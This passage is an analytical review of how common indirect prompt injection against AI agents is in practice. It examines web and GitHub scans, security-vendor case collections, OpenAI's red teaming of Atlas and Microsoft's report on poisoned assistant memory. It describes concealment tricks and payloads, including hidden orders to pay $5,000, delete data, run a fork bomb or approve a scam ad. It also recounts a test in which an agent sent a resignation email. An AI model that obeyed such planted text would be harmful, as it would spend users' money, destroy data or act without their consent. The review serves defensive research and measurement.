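Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages they had found. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained a planted instruction. The figure was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve.

The rise from 66% to 100% in a year doesn't show whether planted instructions became more common, because the researchers began with pages that had an instruction in October 2025 and looked backward. They couldn't see pages whose owners had removed one before then. They found 5,672 pages that already had the text a year earlier. If 6,000 pages in the same part of the web had such text at that time, the number grew to 9,676 by October 2025. If 15,000 pages had it and most of the owners later deleted it, the number fell. The Internet Archive check would give 65.8% in both cases.

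The figures show that many planted instructions stay up for a long time. But when the researchers visited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements were gone, often because a job posting had expired or a form had changed. Headers could account for much of the persistence, since operators set them once and may then forget them.

Google compared snapshots from different dates, which is the right way to measure growth. It reports a relative increase of 32% in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but does not give the number of cases at either date. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, or one person adding a line to one site, while an increase from 2,500 to 3,300, which is also 32%, would be hard to explain that way. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not say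 whether it adjusted for their size.

Google's 32% rise may have started from a small number, judging roughly by the other study. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to obtain data and 157 destructive or similar commands, two groups that together match Google's malicious category fairly well. These 170 instances came from no more than 34 hosts. Google's total could be several times larger, because it searched whole snapshots, used different phrases and defined the category in its own way. Even so, a few sites might be enough to produce a 32% rise.

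The percentage also covers only the malicious category, which excludes pranks, promotion and requests to stay away. Readers of some press coverage may have missed this, because Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) listed search manipulation among the malicious types.

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue (a report of a problem) and pull request (a proposed change to code) that users created on GitHub from June to September 2026. Their measurement is more informative because they knew the exact total for each month. Hidden text addressed to AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million. The categories matter because most of this increase came from software projects leaving notes for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June and 5, 8 and 4 in the following months, but 11 of the June attacks came from a single account on a single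 day, so there was no clear trend in either direction.

### Advanced attacks and places the scans did not reach

Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft techniques researchers published in 2025. It concludes that attackers have not yet used this research on a large scale. This is probably its most important finding for users of browsing agents, because the serious attacks in researchers' tests were of that kind.

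Google's result is good evidence against widespread use of known attacks on public pages, and much weaker evidence about targeted attacks. If many people were using published attacks, a search of billions of pages would likely have turned up some careless copies. But a phrase search is best at finding crude attacks. A competent attacker would avoid phrases that every filter looks for, and would have little reason to leave the instruction on an ordinary public page for months, where crawlers could find it. An email or calendar invitation sent to one person would never enter Common Crawl.

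Social media is the largest public space that neither scan covered. Google wrote that people had already observed prompt injections there and that it would leave them for a separate study, which does not seem to have appeared. Its results could differ a good deal from those of the two scans, since most of what an agent would read on such sites is posts by strangers.

Researchers who looked outside the open web have found a different mixture of aims. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of résumés, over a thousand times the rate for web pages. Job applicants have an obvious motive to plant instructions, and they can guess that an AI system will screen their résumés.

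Attacks on GitHub were rare but better targeted than those on the web. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, or one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access keys, more than Khodayari and colleagues found in their entire dataset. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's public configuration. It shows which agent will read a post and what that agent can do. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't know whose agent will read it, which may be one reason so few people have tried to steal anything that way.

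Some of the GitHub attackers may not have been criminals, either. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the same services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher from a criminal.

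## Attack pages found by security companies

Security companies also find planted instructions in telemetry, the data their products collect in ordinary use. They publish some of the pages with their addresses and code, so outsiders can judge what each page's author probably wanted. Unit 42 published one such collection in March 2026, and Forcepoint published ten pages in April. Neither company documents a case in which an agent obeyed the instructions.

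### An advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a page that the company first reported in December 2025. The page advertises "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Clicking the discount brings up a purchase button that leads to a shop at another address. The page's code also contains hidden text for an AI system that checks advertisements. In this text, the scammer claims that new instructions have replaced the system's old ones and that a compliance team has already validated the ad, and repeats the verdict the system is supposed to give.

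An ad checker reads pages written by strangers, as a browsing agent does, and an attacker could hide instructions for a browsing agent in the same ways. Unlike a browsing agent, an ad checker works for an advertising platform, and it would do harm by letting the ad through to human shoppers.

Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts in the page, all pressing for approval in different forms:

- Some of the text is invisible to people because it is tiny, transparent, outside the visible area or the same color as the background.
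- Some is in parts of the code that browsers don't show as text, such as data attached to a page element.
- A script decodes some of it after the page has loaded, in places after a delay, so a scanner that reads only the original code misses it.
- Some is disguised against keyword filters, with invisible characters between the letters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, or one sentence split across several elements.
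- Some repeats the order in other languages, or imitates a data record in which the ad has already passed.

The attacker repeats the instruction in several forms because they don't know what software will review the page. One ad checker might strip out hidden elements, another might delete suspicious phrases, and a third might work from a screenshot. Each form gets past some of these checkers and fails against others, so the attacker includes them all, which takes almost no extra effort.

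Repeating the order makes the model more likely to receive it, but the 24 attempts are not independent. A model that recognizes one copy as a trick will probably reject the others too, so the formula given earlier for repeated attempts would overstate the chance of success. The crude copies also make the page easier to find, because a keyword filter that misses the encoded versions may still catch them.

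Oddly, the page's author also labeled the copies in the code with a layer number and the name of the technique. Unit 42 presents the page as a sign that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, but the labels could instead mean that the scammer worked through a published list of tricks or had a language model write the page. Either way, the fake discount and comments leave little doubt that the page is a scam.

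Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, although it calls the page the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review in its heading. It also doesn't say whether the scammer ever submitted the ad to a platform that uses such a checker. The page is good evidence that someone tried to deceive an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that a reviewer read its text.

### Unit 42's other cases

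Unit 42 describes twelve more cases, two of which promote a business. One site claims to be the official Indian site of a betting brand, and a visible line in its footer calls it the only trusted source. Unit 42 considers it a phishing site, so an AI assistant that repeated the claim would send people to criminals. The other site promotes a spa in Costa Rica, with hidden text that demands positive reviews and favorable comparisons. The spa looks like an ordinary business using improper methods to advertise, and other companies have done similar things. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies in February 2026 that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into the memory of AI assistants.

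Four cases involve payments, and these are the ones most relevant to browsing agents, which may have access to a user's payment accounts:

- A script on a site that seems to sell an AI service to programmers tells the agent to take the user to the subscription page for a "Pro" plan and start a Google login.
- A site that offers 3D models has text in its metadata that directs AI systems to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe.
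- A running blog has off-screen text that tells an agent to buy a $45 pair of shoes at once, preferably by credit card.
- Two sites with related names contain a hidden order to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

It is hard to tell whether the running-shoe page is a real attack or a researcher's test. Its hidden text presents the purchase as part of a test that the agent will fail if it delays. Unit 42 notes that attackers often disguise malicious requests as testing, but a researcher testing agents might write similar text. Checking whether the payment link takes money and whether the buyer receives the shoes would help more than studying the wording.

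Two sites contain destructive commands. One has a single hidden line that tells the reader to delete its database. The other has an objection to data scraping, along with a command to erase the whole file system and a "fork bomb", a short program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources.

The remaining four appear to be on personal sites. A job seeker's page has text telling AI screeners that the candidate is extremely qualified and telling other AI systems to stay away, the same trick as the hidden text in résumés. On another site, the copyright notice continues with a message to readers who work at a company. Unit 42 interprets this message as an attempt to get contact data. A third site has an instruction to produce irrelevant output after what looks like the start of an administrator's session. The last has an instruction to output the word "cabbage" five million times.

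### Shares without a total

Irrelevant output is the most common aim across Unit 42's telemetry, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and attempts to get past AI content moderation, as in the glasses ad, at 9.5%. Search manipulation and demands that AI systems stay away account for 8.1% each, and unauthorized payments for 6.2%.

Unit 42 does not say how many pages or instructions these percentages are based on. If it counted every instruction separately, a single page could strongly affect the results. If the total were about 250 instructions, the 24 attempts in the glasses ad would account for the entire 9.5% that tried to deceive AI moderators. If the total were 25,000, they would be only about 1% of roughly 2,400 such attempts.

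The shares also differ a lot from what Khodayari and colleagues found. Destructive and similar commands were about 1% of their instances, compared with 14.2% in Unit 42's telemetry. Unit 42 explains little about how it selected its pages, and its percentages describe only those pages. A company that looks for malicious sites on behalf of customers will probably collect more of the alarming cases than a scan of the general web. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimated how common planted instructions are on the public web.

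The two datasets also differ in how much text is concealed. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of its cases as visible text, though this includes footers that few people read, such as the one on the betting site. It classes 19.8% as text in HTML attributes, 16.9% as text hidden with CSS, 6.5% as tiny text, 4.9% as text that matches the background color and 3.5% as off-screen text. The share of invisible text was much higher in the academic scan, at 87%, probably in large part because of headers, which are not among Unit 42's main delivery methods.

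The elaborate glasses ad is unusual, since about three quarters of the pages in Unit 42's telemetry contain only one instruction. Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the methods used to persuade the model as social engineering, which mostly means claiming authority or presenting the instruction as legitimate. Another 7.0% imitate data formats, and 2.1% use several languages.

### What the severity grades measure

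Unit 42 assigns each case one of four grades. Its definitions, in shortened form, and its cases are:

| Grade | Definition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spoils output without lasting harm | Irrelevant output, "cabbage" |
| Medium | Biases a judgment outside financial matters | Job candidate, spa reviews |
| High | Seeks money or helps deliver a scam | Glasses ad, betting site, four payment cases |
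| Critical | Attacks the underlying system or private data on a large scale | Two sites with destructive commands, request for company contacts |

Unit 42 grades each attack by the harm its planted instructions could do if an AI followed them, not by what happened afterward. It explains that defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed. Grading this way is reasonable when no data on success exist, but it gives some strange results.

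For example, the line about deleting a database ranks above the glasses ad. To do any damage, it would have to reach an agent that controls a database, and that agent would have to obey a stray line on a web page without anyone's approval. A browsing agent comparing products has no database to delete. The glasses ad needs an ad checker to approve an ad, which is part of its normal work.

The grades reflect the size of a possible loss but not its probability, so a "high" case can have a larger expected loss than a "critical" one. To use invented numbers, if a "critical" deletion command has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and a "high" hidden order in a scam ad has a 1% chance of costing a shopper $50, multiplying each loss by its probability gives expected losses of 10 cents and 50 cents.

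The "cabbage" request is a useful check because its author has explained why he wrote it. Eric Bailey, who writes about web design and accessibility, was upset to learn that OpenAI had used his writing without his consent. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, he explains that he put the request after every blog post to make copying his work expensive and ideally to crash the model, though he doubted it would work. His post now gives the number as one hundred thousand, but Bell's commentary of the same title quotes the five million that Unit 42 found.

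"Low" seems the right grade for Bailey's request, since a browsing agent that obeyed it would give its user a useless answer and perhaps use up some of a paid allowance. The page with the fork bomb is graded "critical" because it requests a dangerous command, while Bailey's request concerns a vegetable. But that page also objects to scraping, so its author may have had the same motive as Bailey. Unit 42 says it grades "attacker intent", but in practice it grades the requested action, which may not reflect the intent.

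Unit 42 classes 14.2% of cases as data destruction, but that figure may overstate how many people who plant instructions are trying to destroy somebody's data. Some could be website owners who are angry at AI companies and know a famous deletion command.

### Forcepoint's ten pages

Forcepoint's research group, X-Labs, searched for pages with phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions or that address language models directly. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of the results. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* dates them to April 2026. Sewani classifies them by aim and technique, much as Unit 42 does, and usually picks the most threatening interpretation. The last column of this table gives a milder interpretation where the page supports one.

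| Requested action | Sewani's interpretation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Send a secret access key; don't reveal "the flag" | Data theft | A hacking puzzle, protected against AI solvers |
| Refuse to discuss the page, or write a poem about corn | Denial of service | A protest or joke |
| Open the site's administration page | Unauthorized navigation | A trap for AI visitors |
| Send the user to the site itself | Traffic hijacking | Self-promotion |
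| Credit the blog's author, offer his consulting, add the word "cows" | Output hijacking | Self-promotion and a joke |
| Delete files in a particular folder | Data destruction | A prank or test |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Financial fraud | A prank |
| Change the output, using text hidden on a design site | A probe for vulnerable AI systems | A copied protest |
| Refuse to respond | Denial of service | A joke |
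| Donate through Stripe | Donation scam | A site owner asking for money |

Sewani takes this line as an attempt to hide the injection, but the word "flag" fits a hacking puzzle better. In hacking competitions, a flag is a secret string that players have to find. A puzzle author would have a good reason to tell AI assistants not to reveal it, while a thief who wanted access keys would have no reason to mention it. The request for a key might still be real.

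The request to refuse is in a code comment labeled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the attacker chose this label so the comment would pass for a developer's note if someone inspected the code. But it could just as well be a real developer's note, written as a joke. Sewani calls this page the most technically sophisticated of the ten because it combines imitation system tags with a string that supposedly triggers refusals in Anthropic's models.

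The page that sends agents to an administration page might be a honeypot. A site owner gains only the knowledge that the visitor was an AI system following hidden text when an agent visits the site's own login page. Sewani worries that an agent with a logged-in session could expose private information. That would be a serious concern if an outsider had planted the text, but he does not say who planted it.

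Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* called several of the examples "fairly innocuous". Sewani, however, concludes that every case follows a chain in which an agent reads the page and then takes a real-world action. His post shows the text on the ten pages, but it doesn't show an agent visiting them or following the instructions, or any resulting loss.

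### How far the two reports overlap

Unit 42 had already published the $5,000 payment order that Forcepoint reported. Both companies found it on the site Perceptive Pumpkin. Unit 42 also found it on a second site, Shifty Pumpkin, and the PayPal link in its report also uses that name. Infosecurity Magazine described all ten of Forcepoint's payloads as new, but Unit 42 had published this one the month before. Counting a $5,000 order from each report would therefore count the same one twice.

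Forcepoint's deletion command is a separate find, since the site is not on Unit 42's list. It also differs in that the text is visible in an ordinary content box and names one folder, which Sewani thinks holds backups. Someone who wanted to harm strangers would more likely name a location that exists on every computer, as the fork bomb page does.

It is harder to tell whether the donation requests are separate attacks. Both companies describe a site whose metadata directs AI systems to a Stripe payment page, but the sites have different names. The same person could run both sites, or one site owner could have copied the other. Sewani does not compare the payment links, which might settle the question.

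Unit 42 lists 16 addresses and Forcepoint lists 10, for a total of 25 after removing one duplicate. The two pumpkin sites probably share an operator, as do the glasses ad and its shop, so the published lists represent at most about 23 operators. Unit 42 may have seen many more in its telemetry, but outsiders can't check those.

Forcepoint's results may also overlap with the academic scan. The page that sends users to its own site uses invisible text with an order to visit and then stop, a method Sewani says is among the most widely deployed. Khodayari and colleagues found a very similar template 1,262 times, but on only one host. They withheld the addresses, so nobody can tell from the published data whether it is the same site. If it is, the method seems popular only because one owner put the text on hundreds of pages.

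### Shared wording and organized tooling

Sewani argues that templates shared across several sites "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". He also suspects that the hidden text on the design site is a test that attackers distribute widely to find vulnerable AI systems before sending something worse. If he were right, these pages would be more worrying, because a group with shared tools could replace joke instructions with instructions to steal on many sites at once.

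The evidence for this is weak. Forcepoint searched for a few set phrases, so its results were bound to share wording. The ten pages otherwise have little in common. Their requests range from a poem to a payment, and they hide the text in different ways. Help Net Security quoted Sewani's inference but reported that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Copying also explains shared wording, and in one case it happened in public. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* recounts that after Bailey described his idea, another web developer adopted it on every page of his own site, but asked for a sea shanty instead of cabbages. He published the code for anyone to use. Bell wrote that his site, Piccalilli, would probably do something similar. Someone searching for the phrase would find the same opening words on all of these sites and could easily conclude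 that they came from a common toolkit, rather than from a few friends and readers.

The way some pages hide their text also suggests that it was written by web designers with a grudge against AI companies rather than by criminals. Bailey and the developer with the sea shanty both made sure that screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, would skip the hidden text. The design site in Forcepoint's list uses the same kind of markup, which Sewani calls "accessibility attribute abuse". A criminal might do this too, to avoid complaints, but sparing blind visitors is the first thing such a designer would think of, and many designers know this common markup.

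A payment account, server or piece of unusual code shared by sites with no visible connection would be stronger evidence of organized attackers. The two pumpkin sites share a PayPal account, but their names are obviously related, as you would expect if one person ran both.

### Sorting crime from protest

The glasses ad and the fake betting site look most like crime, and the best evidence in both cases is that they deceive people. Unit 42 could reasonably have called either one a scam without the planted instructions. This suggests that a page's visible content may reveal more about its author than the hidden text does.

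The intent behind the $5,000 order is less clear. Sewani takes the exact amount, link and steps as proof that the author meant it for immediate use. But these details take seconds to write, and a PayPal link identifies an account that PayPal can close. The amount is also large enough that many users would notice it. The author could have been attempting theft or joking, but an agent that obeyed would lose the user's money either way. The intent behind the running shoes and donation requests is similarly unclear.

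Most of the rest look like promotion, protest, jokes or traps. To screen out articles about prompt injection, Sewani recommends checking whether the text is hidden and whether it gives an AI system an order. Bailey's text meets both criteria, so it would still count as an attack. Separating protesters from criminals requires knowing who benefits if the agent obeys.

The two companies have little commercial reason to make that distinction. Unit 42 opens its report with four Palo Alto Networks products that it says protect customers against these threats, including a web filter and the Prisma Browser. Forcepoint also sells web security, and Sewani ends by saying that its Real Time Analytics blocks the addresses. If that is literally true, Forcepoint's customers can no longer open the blog whose author asked for the word "cows". Unit 42 put Bailey's page on its list of "indicators of compromise"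 (signs of an attack that defenders should look for), alongside the betting site and the glasses scam.

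## What the developers of browsing agents see and publish

Unit 42 and Forcepoint could see only the planted instructions, but the companies that run browsing agents also process what the agents read. OpenAI has written several times about attacks on its former browser, ChatGPT Atlas. It has explained in some detail how it looks for weaknesses in its agent, but has said very little about how often outsiders attacked the agent's users.

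### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

OpenAI gave few details about its defenses at first. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier product. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then posted a longer explanation on Twitter. In December, OpenAI described its main method in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

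The method is automated red teaming, which means using software to attack your own product before others do. OpenAI trained a language model to write planted instructions. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The process has five steps:

1. The attack model drafts an instruction that the browsing agent might find in, say, an email.
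2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had read the draft, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attack model uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.
4. Training strengthens the choices that produced successful attacks.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that work on the current one. It also uses the records to improve its monitors, the safety instructions that the agent's model receives, and other safeguards.

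Reinforcement learning suits this task because a serious attack takes many steps, and whether it worked is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks got an agent to output a certain phrase or take one wrong action, while its attack model can lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The attack model also found strategies that were new to OpenAI's human testers. One reason is that it has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders and which can show why a draft attack failed.

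OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users but did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the retraining. Such rates would need careful interpretation, because a model trained on a set of attacks will probably do well against that set. The useful figure is how often attacks that were not in its training succeed.

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, doubts that this approach goes far enough. He thinks red teaming can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place, because it does not limit what an agent may do or whose instructions it follows (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI itself expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, so the two mainly disagree about the remaining risk. OpenAI is optimistic that its method can "materially reduce real-world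 risk", while Eriksen thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for ordinary users. Neither gives a figure for the real-world risk, which they would need to settle this.

### The resignation email

OpenAI illustrated the method with an attack that its attack model had found. The model placed an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email, treated the instruction as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

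This was an internal test in which OpenAI's own software wrote the email, and no real employee resigned. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), nevertheless lists "sending unauthorized emails" as harm that has already happened, probably because of this test.

The test is fairly realistic. Any stranger can send an email, and a request for an out-of-office reply is as ordinary as Brave's request for a summary. But OpenAI does not say how often the attack worked. It says it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email, but doesn't explain in its written account what happened to that step. If the request for confirmation was approved automatically in the test, a real user would have had a chance to refuse.

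According to Tech Digest, OpenAI said the updated safeguards detected and blocked the attack. This was an easy test, since OpenAI had used the same attack to improve them.

### What OpenAI's monitors catch

OpenAI relies partly on AI monitors to detect and block injections in real use. In November 2025, it wrote that it can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack. The monitors also catch researchers and others who test injections on its platform.

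An alarm can therefore come from an ordinary user whose agent read a planted instruction, a researcher testing one on their own account, or a criminal rehearsing an attack. Only the first counts as a user's exposure to a real attack. The total number of alarms could rise just because a well-publicized demonstration led curious people to try the same attack on their own browsers.

OpenAI could probably tell many of these cases apart. An account whose agent reads twenty versions of the same instruction in an afternoon most likely belongs to a tester. If the same instruction reaches dozens of unrelated accounts, someone is probably attacking users, or at least has put the text on a page people visit. OpenAI's posts about its monitors don't include this breakdown.

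A count of blocked attacks would also leave out attacks the monitors miss. If OpenAI reported twice as many blocked attacks next year, the cause might be more attacks or better monitors.

OpenAI also learns about attacks through its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. For prompt injection, OpenAI pays researchers who show a realistic way to expose a user's data. One of OpenAI's own examples, an apartment listing that tricks an agent into recommending it, would not seem to qualify. Researchers therefore have more reason to report data theft than bad advice, although attackers on the web may more often be trying to make agents give bad advice.

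Tech Digest reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new defenses had measurably reduced successful injections. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI had worked with third parties on security since before Atlas launched. Techlicious also noted that month that OpenAI had not shared whether the defenses had measurably reduced successful injections. The refusal doesn't show that the defenses failed, since successful attacks may have been too rare to show a change, or OpenAI may have had no reliable way to count them.

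### What OpenAI said about real attacks in 2026

OpenAI came closer to describing real attacks in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). It wrote that the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT usually try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses. In the remaining cases, which it calls rare, the model complies and another safeguard has to block the transfer.

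OpenAI in effect acknowledges that the model sometimes complies. However, the attacks that people "develop" against ChatGPT may include researchers' tests, and OpenAI does not say how many attacks it means or mention any victims. In November, OpenAI said it had not seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. The later statement does not show whether attacks had increased since then, because it describes what usually happens when someone tries the technique rather than how many attackers use it.

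Outside security researchers reported OpenAI's example in 2025. It is an email that looks like a routine message about a company restructuring. The email says the assistant has permission to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source about a new employee process. That request suits the attack unusually well because it practically tells the agent to follow up on the attacker's message. The risk might be much lower for someone who only wanted a list of unread emails.

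The email also doesn't tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions, so phrase searches like those in the web scans would probably miss this style of attack. OpenAI says that the most effective real attacks increasingly use this kind of social engineering, and that filters that screen incoming text usually fail to catch them. A developer's monitors would have the same problem if they checked only the text that an agent reads.

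OpenAI's additional safeguard, Safe Url, checks what the agent is about to send. As OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a web address can carry information to the site it points to. An attacker can tell an agent to open an address with a secret added to the end, and the site's log will record the secret, whatever the page displays. When Safe Url detects that an address would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation, it asks the user to approve the transmission or blocks it. OpenAI also applied this check to navigation in Atlas.

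The number of times Safe Url intervened would be informative, because each intervention involves an action the agent was about to take. Some interventions would still have innocent causes. For example, an agent has to put private information into a URL when it looks up directions from the user's home.

Safeguards like this can have gaps. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the security company Check Point had found a hidden way to get messages and uploaded files out of ChatGPT. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 20 February, and The Hacker News wrote that there was no evidence of malicious use. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone looked for evidence and whether OpenAI's records would have contained it. Because the flaw could leak data without the user's knowledge, it might also have left little trace in those records.

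### Product decisions as evidence

OpenAI's product decisions give some indication of how seriously it takes the risk. In February 2026, it announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for users who need the strictest protection against data theft, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off some features completely, including Agent Mode, which acts on websites for the user.

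OpenAI said in February that most users did not need Lockdown Mode, but in June it began offering the setting to personal accounts. The expansion is weak evidence that attacks had become more common, because OpenAI had announced the plan in February.

The "Elevated Risk" labels mark features, including some in Atlas, with risks that OpenAI says the industry has not yet fully addressed. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It has not published a risk threshold or rate, so users will have to trust its judgment when it removes a label.

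BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that James Sun of OpenAI connected the decision to end Atlas with the team's work on the ChatGPT desktop app. In its notice to users, OpenAI mentioned security only as a reason to stop using a browser that it would no longer maintain. OpenAI may not have published all its reasons, but nothing public connects the closure to an attack on users.

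### Figures from other developers

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that targeted attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeed "more than three times out of ten attempts". This figure comes from a test, not from people using Claude in Chrome.

The 30% figure could be the chance that each attempt succeeds, or the share of attacks that succeed at least once within a set number of attempts, which security tests often report. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance, an attacker with ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. If the figure instead means that 30% of attacks succeeded within ten independent attempts, each attempt had only about a 3.5% chance. In either case, Anthropic's developers or testers chose the attacks, so the result doesn't measure how often a user's agent encounters one.

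Microsoft has published counts from real traffic, in a February 2026 report on links that promote companies to AI assistants (Microsoft, 2026). They are not counts of attacks on browsing agents, however. The main figures from the four companies compare as follows:

| Company | Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One email attack worked 50% of the time | A test, reported by outside researchers |
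| OpenAI | Most known attacks on ChatGPT fail | Cases OpenAI knows of, possibly including tests |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 fell for targeted attacks in "more than three times out of ten attempts" | A test |
| Google | Malicious planted instructions rose 32% in three months | Archived web pages |
| Microsoft | 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies | Links in real email traffic |

None of these figures measures how often people using a browsing agent encounter an attack, or how often the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Google's figure measures what people put on web pages, so it would be the same if nobody used auto browse.

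SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Google was the only one of five companies to fix every flaw that Zenity reported before its August 2026 talk. Google also paid Zenity $1,000. The other companies told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing, or had seen them before.

A failure to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that it doesn't work. If an attack succeeds in 20% of attempts and a company tries it five times, there is about a 33% chance that every attempt fails. Both sides would need to report how many attempts they made. These responses are also about tests, so even if Google fixed every reported flaw, that wouldn't show how many Chrome users an attacker had reached before the fixes.

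### Microsoft's report on promotional links

Many AI assistants support links that contain a request, and clicking one opens the assistant with the request already filled in. Microsoft's report describes companies exploiting this by putting such links behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". The request asks for a summary of an article, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in a memory that lasts between conversations, it may favor the company weeks later. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

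With this technique, the assistant receives the text where the user would normally type, as though the user had written it, rather than finding it on a page as it does with the planted instructions in earlier sections. As with BragJack, training a model to distrust web pages would not help much, but showing users the full request before running it might, if they read it.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one of them sold security products. Microsoft describes all of them as real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

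Microsoft also traced the practice to public tools, including CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. Sellers advertise the tools as a way to get websites cited in AI answers. These tools are much better evidence of shared tooling than the similar phrases in Forcepoint's collection, because anyone can inspect them. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 31 companies used them.

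It is hard to tell from these counts how common the practice is. Microsoft doesn't say how many links or emails it examined, and the 50 prompts could have appeared in 50 emails or in millions. A button on a website would appear in Microsoft's data only if someone emailed the link, so the 31 companies are probably a small part of those doing this.

Microsoft observed companies trying to influence assistants, but it does not show that any real user's assistant complied. It illustrates a successful attempt with a saved memory about an invented website. It also describes a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a manipulated assistant's advice. Microsoft says this "isn't a thought experiment", but the provider and the purchase are invented. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people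 had reported earlier.

Microsoft may be able to learn more than it published. It gives customers who use Safe Links, a service that checks links when people click them, a search for clicks on these promotional links. A click is close to exposure because it normally opens the assistant with the request filled in. Microsoft also runs Copilot, an assistant that saves memories. In principle, it could count how many people received such a link, how many clicked it, and how often Copilot saved the claim. Those counts would connect three of the four findings, at least for Copilot, though Microsoft's agreements with customers may not allow it to combine the records.

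### Why developers may keep their rates private

Privacy is one plausible reason, because confirming that an agent complied can mean reading a user's private email. This is a good reason not to publish individual cases without consent, but a weaker one for withholding totals. For their report, Microsoft's researchers used email traffic and published counts without identifying the recipients or the companies.

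A developer may also worry about helping attackers. Success rates for each technique would show attackers which one to use, and a description of what the monitors miss would be even more useful to them. But a total for the previous quarter across all techniques would reveal little that attackers could not learn by testing the product. OpenAI also published the resignation attack, and Microsoft published examples of the promotional prompts.

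Concern for reputation is probably a major reason developers don't publish counts of successful attacks. When OpenAI wrote that prompt injection might never be fully solved, The Decoder ran a headline saying that this cast doubt on "the agentic AI vision", although security researchers had been making the same point for some time. The first company to publish a count could expect worse coverage. It would look less safe than competitors that published nothing, even if its agent was safer, and a company that searched harder for attacks would have a higher count. Publishing would be easier if several developers agreed to do it together, using the same definitions.

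Some companies have also been reluctant to help disclose flaws before anyone was attacked. Trail of Bits did not name the agentic browsers in its January 2026 report because the affected companies had declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw, so users of those browsers could not tell from the report whether it applied to them.

The best reason for caution seems to be that detection is uncertain. Suppose agents came across planted instructions at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about 8 per million pages, and a monitor wrongly flagged one ordinary page in 10,000. For every million pages, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and at most 8 correct ones. A company that published the number of alarms would exaggerate the problem more than tenfold. If it published only the cases its staff had confirmed,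 it would miss every attack that raised no alarm.

### What a useful rate would include

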